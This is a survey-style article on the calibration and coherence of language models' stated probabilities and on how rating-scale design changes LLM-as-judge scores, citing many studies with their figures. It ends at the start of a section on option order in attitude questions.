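A model that writes 95 or 100 almost every time might vary its answers more if it chose from a short list of confidence levels described in words. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* tested this idea with a screen adapted from clinical questionnaires, which use similar checks to detect answers too uniform to interpret. Cacioli registered the predictions in advance, then gave seven small instruction-tuned models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the scores were 95 or higher, and all seven models failed the screen.

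The screen counts any score of 50 or more as high confidence. A model fails if more than 95% of its scores fall on the same side of 50, or if it is highly confident in nearly all its wrong answers. This test is crude, because a model whose scores are all high fails even if those scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. The models tested had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68, so their scores gave a little information about which answers were right, but rarely enough to act on.

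With the worded classes, accuracy on the trivia questions fell from between 59% and 76% to below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt is the likely cause. It told the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, but there was no answer above, so the models probably named a class and skipped the question. Cacioli accepts that the failure may be specific to this prompt. Kumaran used nearly the same ten classes but asked for them in a separate request after the model had answered, so the classes couldn't interfere with the answer.

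Only a few studies compare words and numbers under otherwise similar conditions. In Kumaran's results, the AUROC ranges for classes and numbers overlap almost completely. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* reports a small advantage for numbers. GPT-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times, and the researchers took a vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. Accuracy was 73.1% with no weights, 75.3% with three worded levels and 78.3% with a score from 0 to 10. The score has more levels than the worded scale, and its weights differ more, so the gain may not come from using numbers as such.

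### Reasoning before the report

A model's stated confidence can also depend on how much it writes first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions to a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-32B. In some runs it had to answer at once, and in others it had to reason up to a set length. If it stopped reasoning early, the program added "Wait," to make it continue. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning, because confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80% while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%.

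On mathematics, reasoning also changes the answers, which makes its effect on confidence hard to isolate. The effect is clearer on the factual questions, where about 200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy (51% to 53%) but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. This was close to the 0.89 that Podolak and Verma got by sampling ten answers without reasoning and measuring how much the answers differed.

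They conclude that the model has no hidden sense of confidence to report, and that its score summarizes the alternatives it has just written out. A separate model that read only the reasoning could reconstruct similar scores, which supports the second claim. The first claim is too strong, because the model's AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is above chance, and the models in Kim and Kang's study averaged 0.70 without reasoning. DeepSeek R1 was also trained to reason before answering, so forcing it to reply immediately may understate its ability to judge its own confidence.

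More reasoning doesn't always make stated confidence more accurate. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on logic problems before and after solving them. AUROC fell from 0.77 before to 0.70 after, and ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The timing of the rating mattered less on trivia questions. *CALIBER* notes that a model can only estimate beforehand whether it will solve the problem, while afterwards it can judge a particular answer. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also reports that larger reasoning budgets make models overconfident. Reaching a definite conclusion may raise a model's confidence whether or not its argument is sound.

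Reasoning affects token confidence differently. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings, in one case raising ECE from 0.05 to 0.20. Once the model has written a paragraph concluding that Morisot painted the picture, the token probability of her name might rise from 0.6 to 0.99. That figure measures how reliably the model repeats its own conclusion and misses the chance that a second attempt at the reasoning would end with a different name. When the researchers measured confidence by agreement between repeated attempts, reasoning improved calibration in all sixteen comparisons.

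## Do stated probabilities stay consistent when the question is reworded?

Written numbers, words and token probabilities can differ because they are probabilities of different things. A stricter test of consistency measures the probability the same way each time and changes only the question. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and, in a new conversation, a 45% chance of no rain, the two add up to 115%, so at least one is wrong whether or not it rains. But some changes in wording should change the answer.

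| Change to the question | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Same event, different words | "not X" or "Y or Z", when exactly one of the three is true | The probability stays the same |
| Related event | Rain or no rain | The probabilities differ, but arithmetic links them |
| Irrelevant detail | "I had coffee this morning" | The probability stays the same |
| New evidence | A news headline, or "someone said that..." | The probability may change, but answers based on the same evidence must still fit together |

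### Coherence and guaranteed losses

A set of probabilities is coherent if one probability distribution could have produced all of them. An event then has the same probability however the question describes it, and it is never more probable than a wider event that includes it. The probabilities of an event and its complement (the event not happening) add up to 1. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the first three of these rules to test language models.

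Betting with probabilities that break the rules can guarantee a loss. Each stated probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and a trader can buy or sell any ticket at that price. A Dutch book is a set of these bets that gives the trader a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposed using this theorem to evaluate language models, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied it to forecasts of stock returns.

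In one of their cases, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The probabilities of the two parts add up to only 0.7833. If a ticket pays 1 when the return falls in its range and is priced at the model's probability, a trader can buy tickets on both parts for a total of 0.7833 and sell one on the whole range for 0.8167. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects 1 and owes 1. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the trader keeps 0.0334, or about 0.011 per ticket.

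In general, a trader who stakes b_i on event i, with a negative stake for a sale, receives in outcome j

Σ_i b_i · (M_ij − p_i),

where p_i is the stated probability and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence is the largest profit the trader can guarantee when the stakes, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1. The same number shows how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes them fit, and no smaller adjustment would.

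Coherence isn't accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Fourteen questions about one return

Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges and their combinations make 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The researchers drew 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates, and showed 15 models each stock's previous 60 daily returns without its name. They asked each question in a separate session so the model couldn't see its other answers. Across all the variants, they collected 365,100 answers.

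The guaranteed profit differed about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On an average stock-day, at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities would have to move by 20 percentage points to make its forecasts coherent. Rounding can't explain even the lowest figure, because the models gave probabilities to four decimal places, which limits the effect of rounding to 0.00005.

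Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. This is probably partly because tomorrow's return is hard to predict. If returns followed a normal curve, a forecaster who every day gave each of the four ranges its long-run share as a probability would score about 0.205, so there was little room to do better. Even so, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

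### What else is in the prompt

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Incoherence fell when they asked about an event and its complement in the same query, but rose when the two events were less closely related. It almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events together. The model can evidently produce consistent probabilities when it sees all the questions at once.

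Jhang found a similar effect with pairs of statements about a person, such as "he drives a truck" and "he drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club" for a keen birdwatcher. The second statement can't be more probable than the first. In four model configurations, the combined statement's probability minus the single statement's was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the model answered in separate calls than when it gave all the numbers in one call. These are averages, so they don't show how often a model rated the combined statement as more probable.

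Averaging repeated answers helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, which left little random variation to remove.

More information sometimes made the forecasts less coherent. Listing how many of the 60 returns fell in each range lowered incoherence, but telling the model to count them itself and start from those shares raised it considerably. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a headline about the company raised it a lot. A headline can justify changing a forecast, but the probabilities of the parts should still add up to the probability of the whole. The model may, however, have interpreted the headline differently in each session.

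Irrelevant notes from the person asking increased incoherence by up to ten times. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had a statistically significant effect. So did "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", but that effect is easier to explain. If the 70 pulls every answer toward 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement can both rise, although one should fall when the other rises.

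One of the two strongest notes is a less fair test. In it, the person admitted to knowing little about forecasting but offered a gut feeling of about 70%. Because the note appeared with every question, the model read in one session that the person favoured an event and in another that the person favoured its complement. A model that gave the guess any weight would reasonably raise both probabilities. The other note, "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", doesn't have this problem, since a model can treat it as mild evidence about the stock and still be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* similarly recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, because different roles may justify different probabilities.

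### Success, failure and unknown causes

Adding the probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite can also show which way the model errs. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the probability of success and of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as whether someone passes an exam. The two should add up to 100%. The sum was higher for 14 models, by as much as 16.6 points for GLM-4.7-flash, and lower for Claude Opus 4.6 (by 5.1 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by 7.7 points). When the scenario stated the rate, for example that 25% of applicants get in, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

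The sum of a model's stated probabilities for success and failure can't show whether the model is optimistic or pessimistic, though Cho and Koshiyama call an excess over 100 optimism and a shortfall pessimism. A model that gives success 70 and failure 45 has an excess of 15, and so does one that gives success 45 and failure 70. An excess shows only that the model gives high numbers to whatever the question names, which is closer to acquiescence. Instruction tuning lowered the sum in all five pairs of base and tuned Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama pairs.

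Newer models pass this kind of check easily when the prompt contains enough evidence, but they may fail harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) · P(X | z),

where z stands for something unknown that affects X. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory won't close, and its record suggests a 25.8% chance that it is a careful source. If it is careful, the factory closes with probability 0.114, and if it is careless, with probability 0.374. The overall probability must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate calls. Their probabilities for the possible values of z almost always added up to about 1, but the direct answer often differed from the sum.

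The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Potash mainly measures gaps in log-odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. In log-odds, the average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which had the largest.

Part of each gap could come from the wording of a particular question, so Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings with the same meaning. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. After Potash removed the variation between wordings, the remaining gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's could be zero given the uncertainty. (The remaining gap is a root mean square, so it can exceed the average.) Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's.

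Within every model, answers with large gaps between the two routes were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth. This is partly unavoidable, because two numbers that disagree can't both be right. Users can still use the gap to spot doubtful answers without an answer key, but not to correct them. When Gemini's two routes disagreed strongly, the sum was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku.

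### Three labels and support theory

Li, He and Li (2026), in a different paper also titled *Beyond Calibration*, tested the rules on 160 items in which exactly one of three labels applies. For instance, a second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it, or do neither. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes/no question instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. For Qwen, they used the probability that the first token was "yes".

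Each label was asked about separately, and the three probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items, while Qwen's averaged 0.71. Qwen also answered no to both "the label is X" and "the label is not X" in 196 of 480 pairs. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, it answered yes to both in 47 pairs and no to both in only 10, so part of the incoherence comes from how the researcher reads the probability.

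Jev's pattern resembles one that psychologists find in people. In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain it. The theory holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a pump has failed because of its bearing, its impeller or its intake, and each named cause has a support of 2. "Not the bearing" covers two causes, but people don't fully consider both, so its support is 3 instead of 4. The bearing gets a probability of 2/5, or 0.40, and "not the bearing" gets 0.60, for a total of 1. But each of the three causes gets 0.40 when asked about separately, for a total of 1.20. Spelling out the alternative as "the impeller or the intake" restores its full support of 4 and raises its probability from 0.60 to 4/6,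 or 0.67.

Jev roughly matched the first two predictions. The probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to 1.05 on average, much closer to 1 than the total for the three labels. The third prediction failed because Jev gave "Y or Z" 0.050 less probability than "not X", and Qwen gave it 0.063 less.

The theory in *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) fits Jev better. It attributes the same human pattern to random errors in recalling past cases. If each recalled case has a probability d of being miscounted, a true probability p produces an average judgment of (1 − 2d)·p + d, which is closer to 0.5. The average judgments for an event and its complement still add up to 1, but those for three exclusive events that cover all outcomes add up to 1 + d.

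With d = 0.14, the theory predicts averages of 0.38 for a single label and 0.62 for "Y or Z", close to Jev's 0.380 and 0.624. It also predicts 0.62 for "not X", but Jev's average was 0.674, so the word "not" seems to have its own effect. Jev's answers hardly changed when Li and colleagues repeated the questions, so random error can't be the literal cause. A steady pull toward the middle would give the same averages. The Bayesian sampler, a rival theory, attributes such a pull to a prior expectation. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied that theory to GPT-4 and other models of the time. Neither theory explains Qwen's first-token probabilities, which were too low for all three kinds of question.

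Asking all the questions about an item in one request changed GPT-OSS-120B's coherence but not Jev's. Jev may answer each question independently even when they are sent together, but its design isn't public. When Jev is asked to choose among the three labels, its probabilities do add up to 1, because the system forces them to.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

New evidence should change a probability, so what matters is how far it moves and in which direction. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave 13 models, in 15 configurations, a short description of a scene and a statement about it, such as that it has been raining. Another sentence, beginning either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", then supported or undermined the statement. Jhang measured movement as half the gap between the probabilities given after the supporting and undermining sentences.

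With "you learned", stated probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points in all 15 configurations. With "someone said", the average movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of them, and Jhang couldn't establish a reduction in the other two. A smaller movement is coherent, because hearsay should usually count for less. The dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it can't show whether the models discounted hearsay by the right amount.

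In the seven configurations where Jhang reports it, the "someone said" wording also made movement in the wrong direction more common, by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Jhang concludes that the wording shifts the direction of movement. But if movement shrinks and random variation doesn't, more answers will move in the wrong direction by chance. That could matter for Qwen3-8B, whose repeated answers differed by almost 10 points on average. This explanation is less convincing for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose answers differed by only about 2.

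### One estimate or five

If a model already gives a statement 100%, its estimate can't rise when further evidence supports the statement. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. The table gives results for six configurations. An answer is extreme if it is at most 5 or at least 95.

| Configuration | Movement, one estimate | Reduction with "someone said" | Movement, five estimates | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates |
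|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 15.3 | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 24.6 | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 22.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, but probabilities also moved less in 14 of them. The drop in movement was much larger in some small models than in the large ones. OLMo-2-7B left its probability unchanged after 29% of the sentences when it gave one estimate. With five estimates, it almost always changed its probability, but in the wrong direction about 40% of the time, so most of the extra movement was little better than random.

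Averaging is part of the reason. If a model's best estimate is 98, its other four can be much lower but only slightly higher, so the average falls. Using only the estimate with the highest weight reduced the loss of movement for Qwen3-8B from 7.9 points to 4.6, and turned a loss of 2.3 points for gpt-oss-120b into a gain of 1.7. It didn't help OLMo-2-7B, whose estimates themselves followed the evidence poorly.

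A format that produces fewer extreme answers doesn't necessarily produce more accurate ones. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation*, Jhang told models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100 but brought Claude Sonnet 5.5's about 4 points closer. In a later experiment on problems with a calculable answer, Jhang asked for five estimates, either with or without weights. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.8 points on problems about updating a probability. Using the weights rather than ignoring them changed the error by only 0.05 points. So the format changes the estimates a model gives, as well as how a researcher combines them.

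### Gains and losses

Language models can give different advice when "a 60% chance of success" is reworded as the equivalent "a 40% chance of not succeeding". In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a recommendation in 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. The answer, which could be yes, no or uncertain, changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. The most common change was from uncertain, when the prompt gave the chance of success, to no, when it gave the chance of failure.

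These are decisions, not probabilities, and whether models act on the probabilities they state is a separate question. Smolin and Wilder did find, though, that how strongly weaker models must believe something before acting on it also depends on the wording. In a follow-up with three models, the advice differed in 34% of comparisons between the two wordings, but in only 7% between repeats of the same wording. Stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the difference between wordings to 6.7%, about the same as between repeats. Telling the models to work out the other probability themselves and base their advice on both reduced it only to 22.8%.

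## How does the scale change the scores models give to texts?

Researchers can study scales by having a model score the same text several times and changing only the numbers it may use. This is cleaner than rewording a question, which can slightly change the question's meaning. Because models can score thousands of texts, researchers can vary one feature of the scale at a time. People can also rate the same texts for comparison.

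A toxicity score of 8 out of 10 is a judgment about someone's comment and isn't direct evidence of the model's own attitudes. But a model that takes −5 to mean something different from 0 when rating a comment may do the same when rating its support for a policy. The effect is less likely to be the same size, because an opinion question may lack the evidence that a text provides.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

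Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested 16 scales that differed in three ways. Each scale spanned 3, 5, 11 or 21 whole numbers, was either unsigned (such as 0 to 10) or signed (such as −5 to +5), and allowed either any number in its range or only whole numbers. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, used every scale to rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

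Jo and colleagues then compared pairs of scales that differ in only one feature, using two measures. Numerical sensitivity is the average distance between a text's normalized scores on scales s and t:

(1/N) · Σ_i |z_i,s − z_i,t|.

Semantic sensitivity is the share of texts whose category changes, where scores below 1/3 are low, scores above 2/3 are high and the rest are in the middle. For toxicity, the three categories stand for not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. Here are three invented comments:

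| Comment | Score, 0 to 10 | Normalized | Score, −5 to +5 | Normalized | Distance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.30 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | low to middle |
| B | 7 | 0.70 | +5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | high both times |
| C | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | low both times |

Numerical sensitivity is (0.10 + 0.30 + 0) / 3 = 0.13, and semantic sensitivity is 1/3. Comment B's score moves the most, but only comment A changes category.

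The three features had similar effects on average.

| Feature changed | Numerical sensitivity | Semantic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any number or whole numbers only | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

### Rounding and chance

Rounding accounts for part of these figures. On 3-point scales, allowing only whole numbers moved scores by an average of 0.146. Rounding evenly spread judgments to the nearest of three points would move them by an average of 0.125. On 21-point scales, scores moved by an average of 0.078, but rounding can move a score by at most 0.025, so most of the change must have another cause.

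Rounding can also change a text's category. A judgment of 0.30 rounds to the middle of a 3-point scale (0.50) but to the second point of a 5-point scale (0.25), which counts as low. If judgments were spread evenly, rounding alone would put a quarter of texts in different categories on the two scales.

Random variation increases both measures. Jo and colleagues sampled the three open models at a temperature of 1 and don't report how much scores differ when a model uses the same scale twice. If repeated scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs on the same scale would differ by about 0.056 on average. The figures therefore overstate the systematic effect of the scale, but random variation probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

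The 20% figure is also an average over very different tasks. Depending on the feature changed, 8–10% of film reviews changed category, compared with 13–15% of news sentences and 29–40% of online comments. Film reviews probably changed less partly because most are clearly positive or negative, so their scores are far from the boundaries between categories. The choice of model mattered much less than the task. Raising the open models' reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level reduced the category changes caused by switching sign by only 2.6 percentage points, and didn't reduce those caused by changing the number of points.

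### A zero in the middle

Signed and unsigned scales have the same number of points, so comparing them avoids the rounding problem. When models could use any number in the range, they put 12–22% of comments in the high toxicity category on unsigned scales and 47–52% on signed ones.

Jo and colleagues suggest that models treat 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt told them to give harmless comments the lowest score. On a scale from −10 to +10, a comment 40% of the way from harmless to extremely toxic should get −2, a normalized score of 0.40. A model that starts counting from 0 would give it +4, a normalized score of 0.70, which moves the comment into the high category.

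People showed a similar shift when they rated their success in life, apparently because labeling "not at all successful" as −5 made it sound like failure. Similarly, −10 may suggest the opposite of toxicity, such as kindness, and leave 0 for an ordinary comment. Sentiment and political leaning already run between two opposites, so 0 marks the neutral midpoint the researcher intends. This could explain why the sign mattered less for those two tasks, but toxicity was the only task without two opposite ends, so another difference between the tasks may be responsible.

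The shift may also have a different cause in models. Common toxicity-detection software gives scores from 0 to 1, where 0 means harmless. A model that learned this convention could apply it to a signed scale regardless of what the questioner meant by the negative numbers.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found the same bias with ten models and different texts. Fifteen people rated the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, and the models rated them on four scales. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models' toxicity ratings averaged 0.31 points too high after conversion to the 1–7 scale. A model that always read 0 as harmless would rate a harmless sentence 3 points too high, so the models must have made this mistake only occasionally or in part. The scale from −3 to 3 allowed only whole numbers, and in the study by Jo and colleagues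 the sign also had less effect on whole-number scales.

Jo and colleagues found that detailed rubrics made almost no difference, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts reduced the bias on the signed scale. Their averages imply that it fell from about 0.4 points with the shortest prompt to about 0.15 with the longest. The results may differ because the instructions explained different things. The rubrics divided toxicity into insults, threats and other elements and described mild and severe cases of each, while the longest prompt explained what each number on the scale meant. If the bias comes from misreading the numbers, explaining them should help more than explaining toxicity. But the longest prompt also added scored examples and a reasoning procedure, which may account for some of the reduction.

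Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most models reliable raters regardless of the scale. Changing it shifted the average sentiment score by only 0.06 points (1% of the range) and the average toxicity score by 0.19 points (3%). These shifts are much smaller than the 10% that Jo and colleagues report, mainly because they are shifts in averages over all the texts, where increases and decreases cancel out. The scale therefore matters less to a researcher tracking the average toxicity of a forum than to a moderator deciding whether to remove a particular comment. An average can still change substantially, though, since the largest shift from changing only the scale was 0.93 points.

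### Agreement between people and model judges

Developers often use one model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six models and twelve graduate students to score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items included summaries, chatbot answers and possibly toxic statements. The models and students could give fractional scores on every scale, so the shorter scales didn't force them to round.

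The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely two sets of scores agree. It is close to 1 when the two scores for each item differ little compared with how much the items differ from each other. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small. With 150 items, a 95% confidence interval around 0.853 would be roughly 0.80 to 0.89, although a direct comparison on the same items would be more precise. Agreement was highest on 0–5 for three of the six models, though for GPT-4o the lead over 0–100 was only 0.006. The two scales tied for Llama, and 0–100 did better for Gemini and Mistral. The best scale also depended on the items, with agreement highest on 0–10 for chatbot answers and on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

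The poor result for 0–10 may be due more to the human raters than to the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. The six women were about as consistent with each other on 0–10 as on 0–5, but the ICC among the six men fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The men's agreement with the models also fell more than the women's. With so few raters, one or two people using the 0–10 scale unusually could have caused this.

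Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared each model's scores across three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, was about 0.95 for toxic statements but 0.74 for chatbot answers. This is compatible with Jo and colleagues' finding that toxicity scores are especially sensitive to the scale, because all three scales were unsigned.

### Letters, Roman numerals and the order of the rubric

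Scores can change even when the number of points and their descriptions stay the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave five models a rubric describing the scores from 1 to 5. They replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or listed the descriptions in a different order. The table shows the share of answers whose score changed, across four sets of answers.

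| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 18–20% | 28–37% |
| Roman numerals | 16–23% | 31–40% |
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 20–24% | 32–46% |
| Descriptions in random order | 19–28% | 34–37% |

The judges wrote feedback before giving a score, so any change to the prompt could alter the feedback and then the score. The experiment didn't include a trivial change for comparison, such as an extra blank line, so some of the differences in scores may have little to do with the symbols or the order.

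The new scores were often as good as the old ones. On the two sets with human scores, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people stayed within 0.03 of its original value after every change, and was more often higher than lower. Many of the affected answers were probably borderline, so that either of two scores was defensible. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as letters or a reversed rubric, but the gains were small and differed between models. For example, letters slightly improved DeepSeek-V3's agreement with people on both sets but reduced Qwen3-8B's.

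### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Central tendency is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a clinical test that asks people to draw a clock. A drawing gets 0 if it isn't recognizable as a clock and 5 if it is accurate, and low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. GPT-5 was within one point of the reference score on 92% of 597 drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those with a reference score of 5.

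Some errors toward the middle are unavoidable, because a drawing that belongs at either end of the 0 to 5 scale can only be misscored in that direction. An image model trained specifically on these drawings made errors toward the middle on 25.6% of them, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore showed more central tendency than the image model, but less than the raw figures suggest.

GPT-5's errors also seem to differ between the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it, but to only 2 drawings that deserved a 1, so it could distinguish many of the worst drawings from slightly better ones but tended to avoid the lowest score. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues conclude that the model can use the top score but avoids it when the drawing deserves it. A simpler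 explanation is that GPT-5 couldn't tell drawings that deserved a 4 from those that deserved a 5, since a rater who only disliked giving a 5 would still give it more often to the better drawings.

Giving GPT-5 thirty scored example drawings raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on drawings that deserved a 0. Removing the medical language from the prompt made the scores less accurate overall, which counts against the idea that the model was being cautious about a diagnosis. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to favor middle scores from human ratings during training, but they did not test this.

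Models can also avoid extreme scores when they grade text. *MADRAG* (2026) found this with essays, and showing the model similar essays with their scores helped more than having several models debate the score. But in other studies, scores clustered near the top of the scale or near both ends. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges gave good answers more than 8 out of 10 on average and worse answers only slightly less, which produced many ties. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models rated how negative campaign adverts were from 1 to 9, and one Llama model gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. Models often use only a few of the available scores, but which ones they use depends on the model and the task.

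### Why studies recommend different scales

Studies recommend different scales largely because they define a good score differently.

| Study and task | What counts as good | Best scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang, stated confidence | Separating right answers from wrong ones | 0–20 |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues, mixed texts | Matching people's scores on the same scale | 0–5, with fractions |
| Vaugrante and Hagendorff, sentiment and toxicity | Closeness to people's average rating from 1 to 7 | 0–1 and 0–100 |
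| Preston and Colman, people rating services | Consistency over time and people's preferences | 7, 9 or 10 points |

Scales with the same end points may differ in how many answers they allow. The 0–5 scale did worst in the confidence study, where models could give only six different answers, and best in the study of judges, where fractions allowed many more.

Rounding can also affect which scale has the lowest error. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the average error per sentence for sentiment was 0.41 points on the 1–7 scale and about 0.33 on the two finer scales. The human averages include fractions, but models had to give whole numbers on the 1–7 scale. If errors roughly follow a normal curve, this rounding would raise an average error of 0.33 to about 0.40. For toxicity, the same calculation gives an increase from 0.55 to 0.60, and the actual error on the 1–7 scale was 0.61. So rounding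 alone can explain nearly all of the finer scales' advantage, and those scales may not improve the models' judgments at all.

The best number of points can differ even within one study. Jo and colleagues compared models' political scores with the news outlet's leaning (left, centre or right). Among whole-number scales, agreement was highest with 3 points and lowest with 21, probably because finer scales let models give mild scores that count as centre. For sentiment, they checked whether models ranked reviews in the same order as people did. The 3-point scales did worst on this test because they give many different reviews the same score.

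A model can rank texts correctly even when its scores are far off. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models marked essays from a Brazilian exam out of 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. A scale that lowered all of a model's marks by the same amount would leave its correlation unchanged, but more students would fall below a fixed pass mark.

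The ICC has a different weakness, because it also depends on how much the texts differ from each other. On the 0–5 scale, the models' scores differed from people's by about 10% of the scale for both summaries and sentence pairs, but the ICC was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.91 for the sentence pairs. The likely reason is that the summaries were closer in quality, so errors of the same size hid more of the differences between them.

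Choosing the scale that best matches human labels can even favor one that models misread. In the data that Jo and colleagues used, the human labels put 43% of comments in the high category, which is much closer to the models' results on signed scales than on unsigned ones. But those labels record the share of people who called a comment toxic, while the models rated how toxic it was. If everyone called a mildly rude comment toxic, it would get the highest possible label, but the models should still give it a low score.

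## How do option order, labels and wording change the attitudes models report?

A question about attitudes gives the model no text to judge, so the format may have more influence on the answer.

### The pull of the letter A

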